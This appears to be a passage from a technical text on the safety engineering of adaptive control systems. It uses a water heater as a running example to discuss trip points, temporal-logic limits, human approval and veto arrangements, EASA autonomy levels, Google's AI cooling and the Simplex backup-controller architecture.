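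The maximum rise also needs a justification that holds for every adaptation. A 70 kW element heating 8.4 litres of standing water warms it by about 2 °C per second, whatever the gains are. But if the adapting part could switch in a second element and raise the rate to 3 °C per second, the water could reach 91.5 °C before the protection took effect. The trip point therefore depends on the limit on heating power, and the adapting part must not be able to change either.

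The 86 °C figure leaves unused the 2 seconds that the hazard allows, whereas Diemert and Weber's cut-out trips at 90 °C and has 2 seconds to act. Suppose their cut-out has the same 1.5-second delay and its thermometer reads 1 °C low. If the water is warming at 2 °C per second, it has been above 90 °C for half a second when the cut-out trips and for exactly 2 seconds when it takes effect. Slower warming keeps the water above 90 °C for longer before the cut-out takes effect. At 0.5 °C per second, the total is 3.5 seconds, which is a hazard. If the water settles at 90.5 °C, the thermometer shows 89.5 °C and the cut-out never trips.

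A lower trip point reduces the heater's useful range. The heater could not run at a setpoint of 85 °C if it normally overshot by 2 °C, because the protection would keep shutting it down. A faster valve might help, since reducing the total delay to 0.5 seconds would allow a trip point of 88 °C.

### Writing a limit in signal temporal logic

Sentences like "must not stay above 90 °C for more than 2 seconds" are clear enough for people, but a computer needs an exact version. *Signal temporal logic* (STL) is a notation for conditions on measurements that change over time. Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković (2025), in *RTAMT*, present a software tool that turns STL formulas into monitors. The simplest version of the heater's limit is

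$$\mathbf{G}\,(T \le 90),$$

where $T$ is the outflow temperature in degrees and $\mathbf{G}$ means "always".

Besides a yes or no, STL gives a *robustness* value, which measures how far the system stayed within the limit or went past it. For this formula, it is the smallest value of $90 - T$ over the record. In the earlier heater retuning example, option A peaked at 84 °C, so its robustness is +6. Option B peaked at 93 °C, so its robustness is −3. According to *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026), a value of exactly zero is inconclusive.

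The full limit allows 2 seconds above 90 °C. In STL, this becomes

$$\mathbf{G}\,\mathbf{F}_{[0,2]}\,(T \le 90),$$

where $\mathbf{F}_{[0,2]}$ means "at some point in the next 2 seconds". At every moment, in other words, the water must be at or below 90 °C at least once in the 2 seconds that follow. "At some point" takes the largest value in the window, and "always" takes the smallest value over all windows, so the robustness is

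$$\rho = \min_{t}\ \max_{t' \in [t,\,t+2]} \bigl(90 - T(t')\bigr).$$

Suppose option B steadily heats the water from 90 to 93 °C in 2 seconds, then steadily cools it back to 90 °C in another 2. The worst window runs from one second before the peak to one second after it. The lowest temperature in that window is 91.5 °C, so the robustness is −1.5.

The formula also makes it easier to see that the limit allows brief bursts above 90 °C. If the water jumps to 98 °C for one second and then drops back to 80 °C, every 2-second window contains a moment below 90 °C, so the heater stays within its limit. Burton and McDermid call the difference between what people intend and what they specify the semantic gap. If a one-second burst at 98 °C could hurt someone, the limit needs a second clause, such as $\mathbf{G}\,(T \le 95)$.

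Three practical problems arise when engineers use these values:

- **Delay.** The formula looks 2 seconds ahead, so a monitor has to wait for those readings. Yamaguchi and colleagues' tool rewrites such formulas to look backwards, which makes them computable but delivers the result 2 seconds later. Protection that must prevent a violation therefore still needs a trip point. If the monitor uses discrete samples, it also misses any peak between them.
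- **Empty passes.** Consider the rule "whenever the operator raises the setpoint, the outflow reaches it within 60 seconds". A heater whose setpoint nobody raises keeps this rule perfectly. Yamaguchi and colleagues' tool supports a variant of STL that separates inputs from outputs and can identify such cases, so that engineers do not count them as evidence.
- **Mixed units.** For a formula that joins a temperature limit to a flow limit, the robustness is the smaller of a number of degrees and a number of litres per second. Engineers have to scale the two before the result means much.

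### Which requirements may bend

*RELAX* (Whittle, Bencomo and colleagues, 2010) presents a language for requirements that an adaptive system may relax when conditions are bad. Engineers start with ordinary statements that the system SHALL do something and decide which must always hold, as safety properties must. They mark these as invariants and leave them unchanged. For each of the others, they look for uncertainties that could make it impossible or undesirable to meet in full, and loosen it with phrases such as AS EARLY AS POSSIBLE or AS CLOSE AS POSSIBLE TO.

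In one example, an office system must synchronize a worker's devices every 30 minutes. Under the relaxed version of this requirement, the intervals need only be as close as possible to 30 minutes, so the system can cope with a network fault in ways that nobody listed beforehand.

The heater's 60-second goal could become "the outflow SHALL reach a raised setpoint AS EARLY AS POSSIBLE". The engineers would then add four notes:

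- **ENV**, the relevant conditions: scale on the heating element.
- **MON**, what the instruments can observe: heating power, flow and temperatures.
- **REL**, how the observations reveal the conditions: a slower response to the same power suggests more scale.
- **DEP**, the other requirements involved: the 90 °C limit, which faster heating may bring closer.

Whittle and colleagues define the relaxed phrases with fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to a degree between 0 and 1. Reaching the setpoint at once counts as 1, and the degree falls towards 0 the longer the heater takes, but never gets there. A heater that takes an hour therefore still satisfies the requirement slightly. *The Meaning of Requirements and Adaptation* (2012) criticizes relaxed requirements for this reason, as vague statements that nobody can satisfy or falsify. That objection is decisive for a limit but matters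 less for a goal, since a planner can still use the degrees to rank its options.

A later proposal, *Runtime Resolution of Feature Interactions through Adaptive Requirement Weakening* (2023), mostly removes the vagueness by extending STL so that engineers can limit how far a requirement may be weakened. When two requirements conflict, the system weakens them only as much as necessary. The heater's goal might stretch from 60 seconds to at most 90, and a tester could then be sure that a heater taking 100 seconds had failed.

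Limits that come from a hazard should not bend in this way, and neither should anything the protection relies on, including the trip point, the thermometer's calibration and the rule about who may restart the heater. Goals for speed, comfort and energy use can bend within stated bounds.

Rigid limits may still contain exceptions if people wrote them beforehand, such as the 30 minutes that grid operators have. When a reactor's equipment falls below the performance that safe operation requires, the eCFR rule lets the company either shut down or follow a remedial action that its licence already permits. For plants that reprocess nuclear fuel, the same rule does not require a shutdown that would itself reduce the margin of safety. Neither the operator nor a machine may invent a new exception on the spot in any of these cases. If a limit turns out to be wrong, people have to revise it through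 a controlled change.

### Common errors in writing limits

A limit on a *proxy* restricts something easy to measure instead of the thing that matters. Capping the heater's setpoint at 85 °C would still allow option B, where the water reached 93 °C with a setpoint of 80 °C. In Thomas's example, an aircraft's wheels have locked, so its sensors correctly show a wheel speed of zero while it is still sliding along the runway. Proxies are especially risky in adaptive systems, because a planner that tries many options may choose one that does well only on the proxy.

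Some limits depend on conditions that the system cannot sense. For example, a heater that cannot detect scale cannot apply the limit "Use option 9 only when the element is free of scale." The designer can add a sensor, infer the scale from other readings, drop the option, or replace the condition with something a person can do and record, such as descaling the element every six months.

Limits can also conflict. Suppose one rule keeps the outflow at 60 °C or more to control bacteria, and the owner of a care home later caps it at 45 °C to prevent scalds. No choice of gains satisfies both. Engineers can resolve this conflict by applying the rules in different places, with the heater at 60 °C and a mixing valve cooling the water before it reaches the taps. Whenever engineers add a limit, they should check that at least one allowed setting meets all the limits in every part of the operating domain.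 Where a conflict remains, people need to decide in advance which limit takes priority.

A limit tends to become less reliable over time if nobody is responsible for it. If a laundry asks for water at 92 °C and nobody remembers whether the 90 °C limit came from the risk of scalding or from the rating of a rubber seal, it is hard to judge whether the limit can be raised. Grid operators avoid this problem by assigning each limit to someone. ReliabilityFirst's *System Operating Limits* (2023), a presentation from a regional reliability body, explains that transmission operators give their limits to a reliability coordinator, who oversees a wider area. The coordinator sets the stability limits where instability could affect neighbouring areas or more than one transmission operator, and passes information about the limits to planners and equipment owners. For the heater, it would be enough to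 record beside each limit the hazard it came from, the instrument that measures it and the person who may change it.

A planner should discard every option that breaks a hard limit before it compares the rest. Perhaps the most tempting error is to use an objective in place of the limit. Suppose the heater's planner picks the option with the lowest total penalty, counting one point per second to reach the setpoint and four points per degree above 90 °C. Option A takes 50 seconds, stays within the limit and scores 50. Option B takes 35 seconds, exceeds 90 °C by 3 degrees and scores 47, so the planner picks B. Raising the penalty to 10 points per degree gives B a score of 65, so the planner picks A. But an option that took 25 seconds and peaked at 92 °C would then score 45 and beat them both. Whatever the penalty per degree, the planner can still pick an option that breaks the limit if it is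 fast enough.

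## Choosing between guidance on goals and approval of actions

A written limit rules out some of a system's options, but someone or something still has to choose among the rest. In the heater, the adapting part could choose alone, or a person could accept, reject or interrupt its choices.

Under *goal guidance*, people set objectives, priorities and limits, and the system chooses the actions. The heater's operator might set it to bring the outflow to a new setpoint within 60 seconds and then use as little energy as possible. Under *action approval*, the system proposes an action and waits until a person accepts it. The heater would show the proposed gains and keep the old ones until the operator approved the change. *Supervision with veto* is between these two, because the system acts unless a watching person stops it. The heater might display a notice that its gains will change in ten minutes,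 then change them if nobody objects.

### What the person decides, when, and what silence means

People use "human in the loop" for all three arrangements. The phrase doesn't specify what the person decides, when they decide it, or what happens if they don't respond.

| Arrangement | What the person decides | When | If the person is silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal guidance | Objectives, priorities and limits | Before operation, and whenever they need revising | The system keeps acting within the existing limits |
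| Action approval | Whether one proposed action goes ahead | Before each action | The action does not happen |
| Supervision with veto | Whether to stop the system or take over | Just before or during the action | The action goes ahead |

Operators often don't answer requests for approval, since they may be busy or away, or the message may never arrive. Without an answer the system doesn't act, so requiring approval is safe only when doing nothing is safe. Waiting is fine for a change of gains, because the old gains stay in force. It is dangerous when the flow through a heater halves and its power needs to be cut, because the water keeps getting hotter until someone approves the cut. With a veto, the system acts unless someone objects, so a veto suits only actions that would be acceptable if nobody reviewed them.

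Suppose the heater asks for approval but goes ahead if it gets no reply within five minutes. This works as a veto, though the manual may call it approval, because the heater goes ahead without consent when the operator is away. For each kind of request, the designer should write down how long the system waits and what it does if no one replies.

Most designs need both guidance on goals and approval of actions. Even a heater that asks permission for every change needs goals to generate sensible proposals. It also needs limits that the operator cannot waive by approving a change, so that the operator is never shown an option such as B.

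### The terms in use and EASA's levels

Pfister distinguishes three forms of collaboration between people and adaptive machines. A human-in-the-loop system relies on people for decisions at key points during operation. A human-on-the-loop system works more independently, under a supervisor who can take control. In human-machine teaming, people and machines form partnerships with shared goals. Human-in-the-loop roughly means action approval, and human-on-the-loop roughly means supervision with veto. By this definition, though, a human-in-the-loop system can still take most of its actions without approval.

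Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, propose four modes of oversight for critical infrastructure. They would use human-in-the-loop control for restoring service after a failure, human-on-the-loop control for steady operation, and full automation for tasks such as balancing a power grid within milliseconds. In the fourth mode, "human-in-command", people define the goals, safety limits and thresholds for escalating a decision. This is close to goal guidance, but they reserve it mainly for crises. That seems too narrow, because somebody also has to set the safety constraints for the fully automated mode in advance. A crisis is better seen as a time when people may have to revise the goals quickly.

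Teaming is the hardest to describe in these terms because the division of work changes during operation. In EASA's example, a pilot and an AI system descend an aircraft together. The AI manages speed with the throttle and airbrakes, while the pilot manages attitude and trim. EASA calls the full set of tasks the system could take on the *allocation scheme*, and the set it has at a given moment the *allocation pattern*. A task can move between pilot and machine, but only one of them has it at any time. The designer has to decide what silence means in each pattern and during each handover.

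EASA's 2024 concept paper sorts AI applications by how much authority the person keeps, where authority means being able to make decisions without the other's approval:

| Level | What the system does | The person's authority | Nearest arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps gather and analyse information | Full | Person decides unaided |
| 1B | Helps the person choose between options | Full | Person decides with advice |
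| 2A | Acts automatically under the person's direction | Full | Action approval or close veto |
| 2B | Decides and acts under supervision, sharing tasks with the person | Partial | Veto, with changing tasks |
| 3A | Decides and acts, with the person able to override it after an alert | Limited | Goal guidance, with a veto in emergencies |
| 3B | Decides and acts with nobody involved | None during operation | Goal guidance only |

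The levels do not specify what happens when the pilot does nothing. Level 2A includes a system that configures an aircraft for landing after the pilot has decided on it, which is a form of approval. It also includes a system that proceeds with an automatic landing unless the pilot decides to go around, which is a veto.

A system's EASA level also stays the same throughout its life, even if the crew's role changes between phases of flight. It reflects the most independent thing the system can do, and applicants who are unsure should assume the higher level. A single fixed level suits the purpose of the levels, which is to decide how much evidence a regulator needs, but assigning work to people requires considering each action separately.

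EASA is still extending the scheme. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) adds a Level 0 for AI that processes information without direct interaction with a user or any link to a decision. In the same paper, it warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and tells authorities to ask whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations.

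### Approving the adaptation

The 2024 levels apply only to models that engineers froze before approval, so they do not cover who accepts changes the system makes to itself. In an adaptive system, a person can approve an action, such as raising the heating power, or an adaptation, such as replacing the gains that determine the power.

Approving adaptations takes far less time than approving every command. If the heater's controller sets the power once a second, it issues 86,400 commands a day, and no operator could review them all. If the adapting part retunes the gains twice a day, a person can review both changes. Each approval then covers about 43,200 commands, so one mistaken approval affects all of them.

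*Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* notes that people can take part in chosen functions of the monitor-analyse-plan-execute loop. Approval of an adaptation should come between planning and execution. The approver needs to see the current and proposed gains, the measurement that prompted the change, the predicted peak temperature and how to restore the old setting. People can also contribute earlier in the loop, for example by reporting scale on the heating element.

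A person may approve each change, the menu of permitted changes, or the procedure that generates and tests them. For a Type I heater, the person only has to approve the menu of ten proven gain settings. In a Type III heater, the adapting part produces new neural networks, and an operator would learn nothing useful from reading a network's weights. But an engineer can judge whether the test scenarios are adequate, so it makes more sense to approve the test and set the pass mark than to approve each network.

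The roadmap also suggests that language models could infer users' preferences from their feedback. This might help with comfort or energy use. But an inferred preference is a guess, so it should not change a limit unless someone with the authority to set that limit accepts it.

### When a person can do more harm than good

Approval and veto both assume that a person's judgement improves the result. De Lemos (2020) questioned this assumption for self-adaptive software in a short position paper, *Human in the Loop*. In aviation, the point of no return is the place beyond which an aircraft can no longer get back to its departure airport. The paper uses the phrase for the stage of technical maturity at which any human involvement in operating a self-adaptive system appears to do more harm than good.

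People who operate automated machines use training, manuals and instruments to form a mental model of what the machine will do. If the machine changes its configuration without the operator knowing, that model becomes wrong and familiar actions have unexpected effects. For example, a driver who brakes during an autonomous car's critical manoeuvre may cause an accident. The heater could cause a milder problem. Its operator may have learned that a setpoint of 82 °C leads to a peak of 83 °C. If the adapting part adopts gains overnight that overshoot by 5 °C, the same setpoint will trip the protection at 86 °C and cut off the building's hot water.

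The paper supports the argument with three air accidents. Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic after a faulty speed sensor confused the crew about the state of the aircraft, although other crews had coped with similar sensor failures. On Lion Air Flight 610 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, both operated with Boeing 737 MAX aircraft, software called MCAS pushed the nose down. The pilots did not know MCAS existed and had no training in flying with it active.

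A self-adaptive system may adapt several times, reach a state it cannot handle and then request help from its operator. If nobody can reconstruct how it reached that state, the operator has little basis for choosing what to do. A design that relies on a person as the last resort may therefore fail when it needs that person.

These examples support only part of the argument. MCAS did not change its own configuration in service, and Boeing could have given the pilots the information they lacked. That is at least as good a reason to inform operators as to remove them. The paper measures neither the harm that people do nor the harm they prevent, so a designer cannot use it to judge when a system has passed the point of no return. That point probably differs between functions of the same machine. For example, a passenger may be bad at deciding when to brake but good at judging whether a flooded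 road is passable.

An operator who has a control needs what de Lemos calls configuration awareness, which means being able to see which configuration is in force, when it last changed and why. If a control's effect depends on information the operator cannot see, the designer should display that information, make the control work the same way in every configuration, or remove the control. Before handing a problem to the operator, the system should if possible return to a configuration the operator has practised with.

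### Operator, supervisor and accountable owner

Much of the confusion about oversight comes from treating "the human" as one person with one job. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) separates three human roles. It covers AI that writes, defends and tests software, but the roles also apply to physical plant.

The *operator* performs or approves individual actions, and needs competence in the task, the relevant information and enough time. In Ghanem's scheme, an operator without these does not count as oversight. The *supervisor* watches a system that acts within bounds set in advance, can stop it, and checks a sample of its actions afterwards. The *accountable owner* decides what the system is for, sets the policy on what it may do alone, accepts the remaining risk and answers for the outcome. The owner should be independent of the team that builds or runs the system.

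In a care home, the shift operator might approve a restart of the heater, a maintenance engineer might supervise its retuning, and the safety manager might be the accountable owner. In a small building, one person may have to be both operator and supervisor. Writing down the two jobs separately is still useful, because approving one restart and reviewing a month of retuning require different information and different amounts of time.

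Ghanem defines five levels of autonomy, from manual work to full autonomy. The most important boundary separates systems that need approval for each action from those that act within an "envelope", a set of bounds that an accountable person has authorised beforehand. Actions inside the envelope should be reversible within a time the organisation can tolerate. Ghanem reserves some decisions for people at every level, including whether to change the specification or the envelope, retrain or replace a model, or disable a control.

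The rule on retraining is hard to apply to systems that learn in service, such as the fleet of heaters that would produce 50,000 new networks a day. To keep the rule, an organisation has to stop the systems from learning in service or slow their learning enough for people to approve each new model. Otherwise, people can approve the learning procedure and put fixed limits around whatever it produces, but this is weaker control, and the safety case should not describe it as approval of each model.

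Sharma and Pursiainen give less detail about who does what, but they point out that an infrastructure system may run several modes of oversight at once, or switch between them. A water utility, for example, could let software adjust pump speeds under supervision but require approval before it isolates a district. Staff then need to know which mode applies to which function, especially after a switch.

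### How many approvals one person can handle

Suppose a control room receives 30 requests for approval an hour, and an operator needs 90 seconds for each. That makes 45 minutes of work an hour, so the operator is busy 75 per cent of the time. This sounds manageable, but requests tend to arrive in clusters and some take longer than others. In a simple queue with random arrivals and handling times, the average time from request to answer is

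$$W = \frac{1}{\mu - \lambda} = \frac{1}{40 - 30}\ \text{hour} = 6\ \text{minutes}.$$

$\lambda$ is the number of requests that arrive per hour, and $\mu$ is the number the operator could handle per hour by working without a break. On average, the request spends four and a half of the six minutes waiting for the operator's attention.

The delay rises steeply as the operator gets busier:

| Requests per hour | Operator busy | Average time to an answer |
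|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25% | 2 minutes |
| 20 | 50% | 3 minutes |
| 30 | 75% | 6 minutes |
| 36 | 90% | 15 minutes |
| 40 or more | 100% | Grows without limit |

Averages also hide the slow answers. At 30 requests an hour, one answer in 20 takes more than about 18 minutes.

If every request took exactly 90 seconds, the average would fall to 3.75 minutes. A second operator sharing the same queue would reduce the original six minutes to about 1.75, but adding more operators cannot bring the average below the 90 seconds that a decision takes. The formula may underestimate the delay in an emergency, because it assumes that requests arrive independently. A burst water main could make every heater in a district send a request at once.

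Approval is therefore too slow for the heater's protection, which has to take effect within about 1.5 seconds of the water reaching the trip point, and for a change of gains meant to help the outflow reach a raised setpoint within 60 seconds. If a grid operator had 30 minutes to correct a violation, about one approval in 150 would take all 30, and the others would take some of the time needed for the correction. Approval is practical for adopting option 9 for the winter or adding a setting to the menu, since neither is urgent.

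A slow answer may also arrive after the inflow has changed. The heater should therefore discard approvals older than a stated time and, even with a recent approval, check the flow itself just before it writes the gains.

Even rare approval requests add up when there are many machines. If 1,000 heaters each sent two requests a day, and each request took 90 seconds to review, the reviews would take 50 hours a day and require at least three people on duty around the clock. Operators who fall behind may start accepting requests without reading them. Ghanem argues that approving actions in bulk catches fewer errors than checking a sample from a system with well-chosen bounds. People's ability to do these sample checks reliably still needs testing, but the workload alone makes many approval schemes impractical.

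### Google's data-centre cooling

Google moved from approving a cooling system's actions to guiding its goals at its data centres. In 2016, Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, described a system that recommended settings for cooling equipment such as pumps, chillers and cooling towers. Neural networks trained on past sensor readings predicted how efficiently the building would use energy. Other networks predicted its temperature and pressure over the next hour, so that the software could check its recommendations against the operating constraints. Staff reviewed the recommendations and carried them out. DeepMind reported that the system cut the energy used for cooling by 40 per cent during a live test.

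The staff learned from the system, for instance that it was better to spread the cooling load over more equipment. But they told its developers that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and asked whether the software could achieve similar savings on its own. In *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, Gamble and Gao (2018) announced a successor that controlled the cooling directly. Every five minutes, it collected readings from thousands of sensors, predicted the effects of possible actions and chose those that would use the least energy within the safety constraints. If a person had needed 90 seconds to approve each of the 288 daily rounds, approvals at a single site would have taken more than seven hours a day.

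Several safeguards took the place of approval:

- The software discarded any action whose benefit it could not predict with confidence.
- It checked the remaining actions against constraints that the operators had written.
- The data centre's local control system then checked them again, against its own constraints.
- If the AI violated a safety constraint, control passed automatically and smoothly to a neutral state.
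- Operators could override the AI or leave AI control at any time, in which case conventional rules took over.

The operators set the boundaries in advance and kept a veto, and the AI carried on unless they used it. Google started with a narrow operating range, accepting smaller savings for safety, and planned to widen it as the technology matured. In Ghanem's terms, each widening changes the envelope and is a decision for the accountable owner.

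Gamble and Gao reported that the improvement in energy used per unit of cooling, compared with the historical baseline, grew from 12 per cent at launch to about 30 per cent nine months later, which they credited to additional data. The 30 per cent figure and the earlier 40 per cent do not show whether direct control saved more or less energy than recommendations did, because they came from different trials and the later system had a deliberately narrow range. The gain in staff time was clearer. The announcement does not give figures for how often operators used the override or how often a safeguard intervened, which would better show whether the division of roles worked.

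Outside researchers have been cautious about the savings. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes criticism that the 40 per cent figure lacked peer review and could not be reproduced. It describes a 17.9 per cent cut in cooling costs at Google's data centres as rigorously documented. That cut came from model predictive control, which repeatedly plans several steps ahead using a model of the plant. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that reported savings are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what another site can achieve.

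A later trial provides better evidence. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, tested a similar algorithm on a university campus and in a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. They made the comparison fair through methods such as alternating daily between the AI and the existing rule-based controller, so that both faced similar weather. The AI used about 9 per cent less energy on the campus and 13 per cent less in the other building. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that the AI kept to the comfort constraints about as often as the existing controller, but notes that these were two field experiments, not a broad and lasting rollout.

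In the trial, Luo and colleagues could guarantee limits on actions, such as the permitted range of a setpoint, because the software only considered actions within them. Meeting limits on later measurements, such as a water temperature, depended on the model's predictions being correct, so they could not guarantee those. They added manual adjustments where necessary, and the building's own management system could change an unsafe action before it reached the equipment. The AI retrained its model every day, so a person approving each version would have had a new set of neural networks to review every morning, whereas the limits on actions and the building's own checks applied to all versions.

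This arrangement suits cooling because decisions come minutes apart and people can switch from AI control to a proven rule-based controller whenever they want. An aircraft or a chemical reactor may not allow that much time between decisions or have such a controller to fall back on.

### Assigning the roles

Ghanem's framework assigns a maximum level of autonomy to each kind of action using five criteria: how severe a mistake would be, whether people can undo it, whether a competent person has time to review the action, whether an independent check exists, and whether an attacker could influence the inputs. Ghanem ranks reversibility highest because a mistake does limited harm when people can undo it.

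Ghanem would forbid any action that falls outside the envelope and cannot wait for approval. That may be right for software that could delete a database, but this part of the framework needs changing for physical systems, where inaction can also be dangerous. An automatic train that detects a person on the track has to brake, even though hard braking may injure passengers and nobody has time to approve it. People have to approve such responses in advance and build them into protection that the adapting part cannot change.

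A designer can assign the roles as follows, taking each action and each kind of adaptation separately:

1. **Work out what happens if the system does nothing.** This shows whether waiting for an answer is safe.
2. **Compare the time available with the time a person needs**, including the queue. If there is too little time, rule out approval. People then have to decide in advance what the system may do.
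3. **Ask whether people can undo the effects**, not just the setting. Restoring the old gains takes a second, but it does not heal a scald. If people can notice and reverse the effects before they cause harm, supervision with veto is usually enough.
4. **Consider the worst consequence.** If it is serious and irreversible, and there is time, require approval.
5. **Check what the person can know.** An approver should have relevant information or expertise that the system lacks. If an operator would only be looking at the system's own prediction, either give them an independent measurement or ask someone else to approve the method instead.
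6. **Write down the default for silence**, the time after which an approval expires, and the name of the role responsible.
7. **Add up the requests.** If they would keep a person busy most of the time, go back and replace some approvals with tighter limits set in advance.

Applied to the heater, the procedure might give this result:

| Action or adaptation | Time available | Worst result of a mistake | Who decides | If nobody responds |
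|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shut off at the trip point | About a second | No hot water for a while | Nobody at the time; an engineer sets the trip point beforehand | The heater shuts off |
| Switch between ten proven settings | Minutes | Slow heating or wasted energy | The adapting part; the operator can veto | The switch goes ahead |
| Adopt option 9 for the winter | Days | A scald, if the flow drops | The maintenance engineer approves | The old setting stays |
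| Restart after a trip | Minutes to hours | A scald, if the fault remains | The operator, after inspecting the heater | The heater stays off |
| Add a setting to the menu | Weeks | A scald | The accountable owner, on an engineer's evidence | The menu stays the same |

The engineer's approval of option 9 covers only the decision to adopt it. The heater has to be able to leave that setting without further approval.

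## Handing over to a backup controller when a limit is near

For some limits, such as the heater's 90 °C, there is no time to ask a person, so equipment must enforce them automatically. A common method is to switch control from the adaptive part to a backup controller when the system nears a limit. The backup may stop the process or keep it running in a simpler way.

### Independent cut-outs

In chemical plants and refineries, engineers call a cut-out a *safety instrumented system*. It has a sensor, a logic unit that compares the reading with the trip point, and a final element, such as a valve or circuit breaker, that makes the plant safe. All three are separate from the ordinary control system. For the heater, they would be a second thermometer, a relay, and a valve and power switch that the controller cannot operate.

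A cut-out rarely has to act, so it can be broken for months before anyone notices. Suppose the heater's valve sticks on average once in 50 years, and a technician tests it every year. The chance that it sticks in a given year is about 2 per cent, and it then stays stuck for half a year on average before the test. If the water overheats, the chance that the valve is stuck is therefore about

$$0.02 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 0.01.$$

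Testing every six months would halve this figure. A second valve in the same pipe would reduce it much further, unless scale jammed both.

Cut-outs can also trip when nothing is wrong. Many plants therefore fit three sensors and trip the cut-out when any two show a dangerous value, so one faulty sensor can't cause a shutdown or prevent one.

A cut-out can only stop the process. If stopping is dangerous or too costly, the system needs a backup controller that can take over and keep the process running.

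### The Simplex architecture

The *Simplex architecture* has four parts. An adaptive controller normally runs the process. A backup controller, simple enough for engineers to verify, can replace it. A safety monitor checks whether the backup could still keep the process within its limits, and a switch connects one controller or the other to the process.

In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace the name to a 1998 paper and the principle, "using simplicity to control complexity", to a 2001 article by the computer scientist Lui Sha. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), Nesti, Salamini and colleagues write that engineers first wanted the design so they could test new controllers on dangerous equipment and update control software while it ran.

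The heater's adaptive controller might be the neural network from the Type III design. The backup would cut the power until the water cooled to the setpoint, then run the heater on option 1, the conservative gains. The building would still have hot water, but the heater would take longer to reach a new setpoint.

The safety argument depends on the monitor, the backup and the switch but not on the neural network, so the network can keep changing without new evidence each time. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* considers large models unlikely to be verified directly, so it recommends Simplex.

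### When to switch

A state is *recoverable* if the backup could take over at that moment and keep the system within its limits from then on. These states form the *recoverable region*. This region is smaller than the set of states currently within the limits, because a violation is already unavoidable from some of those states.

Suppose that cutting the heater's power makes the rate of warming fall steadily, by $a = 2$ °C per second every second. If the water is warming at a rate $r$ when the power is cut, its temperature rises by another $r^2/2a$ before it stops. Water at 89 °C warming at 2 °C per second rises by 1 °C and peaks at the 90 °C limit, so the state is just recoverable. At 89.5 °C and the same rate, the water would peak at 90.5 °C, so the state is not recoverable even though the water is still below the limit.

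As with the trip point, the monitor also has to allow for the thermometer's largest error $\varepsilon$ and for the delay $\tau$ before the backup takes effect. The adaptive controller is still in charge during that delay. If $r$ is the fastest rate of warming the water could reach by the end of it, the adaptive controller may continue only while

$$T + \varepsilon + r\tau + \frac{r^2}{2a} \le 90.$$

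A car's stopping distance is the same kind of sum, the distance covered while reacting plus the distance covered while braking. With $\tau = 1$ second, $\varepsilon = 1$ °C and $r = 2$ °C per second, the monitor has to switch to the backup controller at a reading of 86 °C, the same as the trip point calculated earlier.

The general rule, as given in *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022), is

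$$u = \begin{cases} u_{\text{adaptive}} & \text{if } \hat{x} \in R \\ u_{\text{backup}} & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $u$ is the command sent to the equipment, $R$ is the recoverable region and $\hat{x}$ is the state that the monitor predicts if it lets the adaptive controller's command through. In that paper, the prediction covers one control step. It should really reach to the earliest moment at which the backup could take effect, which may be many steps away.

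A more cautious calculation reduces performance because the backup controller takes over earlier. If the designer can show that the water will not warm faster than 0.5 °C per second in the next second, the adaptive controller can continue up to 88.4 °C instead of 86 °C. But this assumes nobody closes a valve in that second. If the flow stopped while the element was running at 65 kW, the water would start warming at almost 2 °C per second, and a handover at 88.4 °C would come too late.

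The main controller has less room to operate when a heater has both a backup controller and a cut-out, because the backup must take over early enough to keep the cut-out, set at 86 °C, from tripping. The water may warm by another 3 °C after the handover, and the two thermometers may disagree by 2 °C, so the handover has to come at 81 °C. With a setpoint of 80 °C, that leaves only 1 °C for overshoot.

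### Working out the recoverable region

For most machines, no simple formula gives the region, so engineers have to estimate it. The tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes two approaches. Engineers can compute a safe set before operation, so the monitor only has to check whether the current state is inside it. Or the monitor can repeatedly simulate the next few seconds under the backup controller during operation, and switch to the backup when the simulated path gets too close to a limit. Checking a stored set is fast, but the set has to cover every situation in advance. Simulation suits surroundings that keep changing, but it needs a good model and enough computing time.

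Nesti and colleagues used a stored set for a pendulum that a motor balances upright on a rotating arm. A small neural network, trained in simulation, normally did the balancing. The backup was a standard linear controller. The state $x$ consisted of two angles and two speeds, and the researchers looked for the largest ellipsoid of states that the backup could bring back to upright:

$$x^{\mathsf T} P x < 1.$$

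The matrix $P$ sets the ellipsoid's shape. The left-hand side works as an instability index, close to 0 when the pendulum is steady and 1 at the edge of the estimated region. When someone pushed the pendulum hard, the index rose and the backup controller took over. After the backup steadied the pendulum, the network resumed control.

An ellipsoid rarely fits the true region well, so it has to leave out many recoverable states to avoid including unrecoverable ones. Nesti and colleagues tested points on the ellipsoid's surface in simulation, varying the model's parameters by 5 per cent, and the backup did not fail from any of them. They acknowledged that such sampling gives no absolute guarantee.

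A safe region computed for the worst surroundings is also smaller than it needs to be in ordinary ones. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, using a wheeled robot that must stay within 1 metre of its planned path. Before operation, they divided the possible bends into narrow ranges of curvature. For each range, they computed the positions and headings from which a backup controller could provably return to the path without straying too far. This took about 100 minutes on a laptop for each version of the backup. While driving, the robot estimates which bends lie ahead and treats a state as safe only if the backup could recover from it on all of them. On a gentle curve, it therefore doesn't have to avoid states that would be dangerous only on a hairpin.

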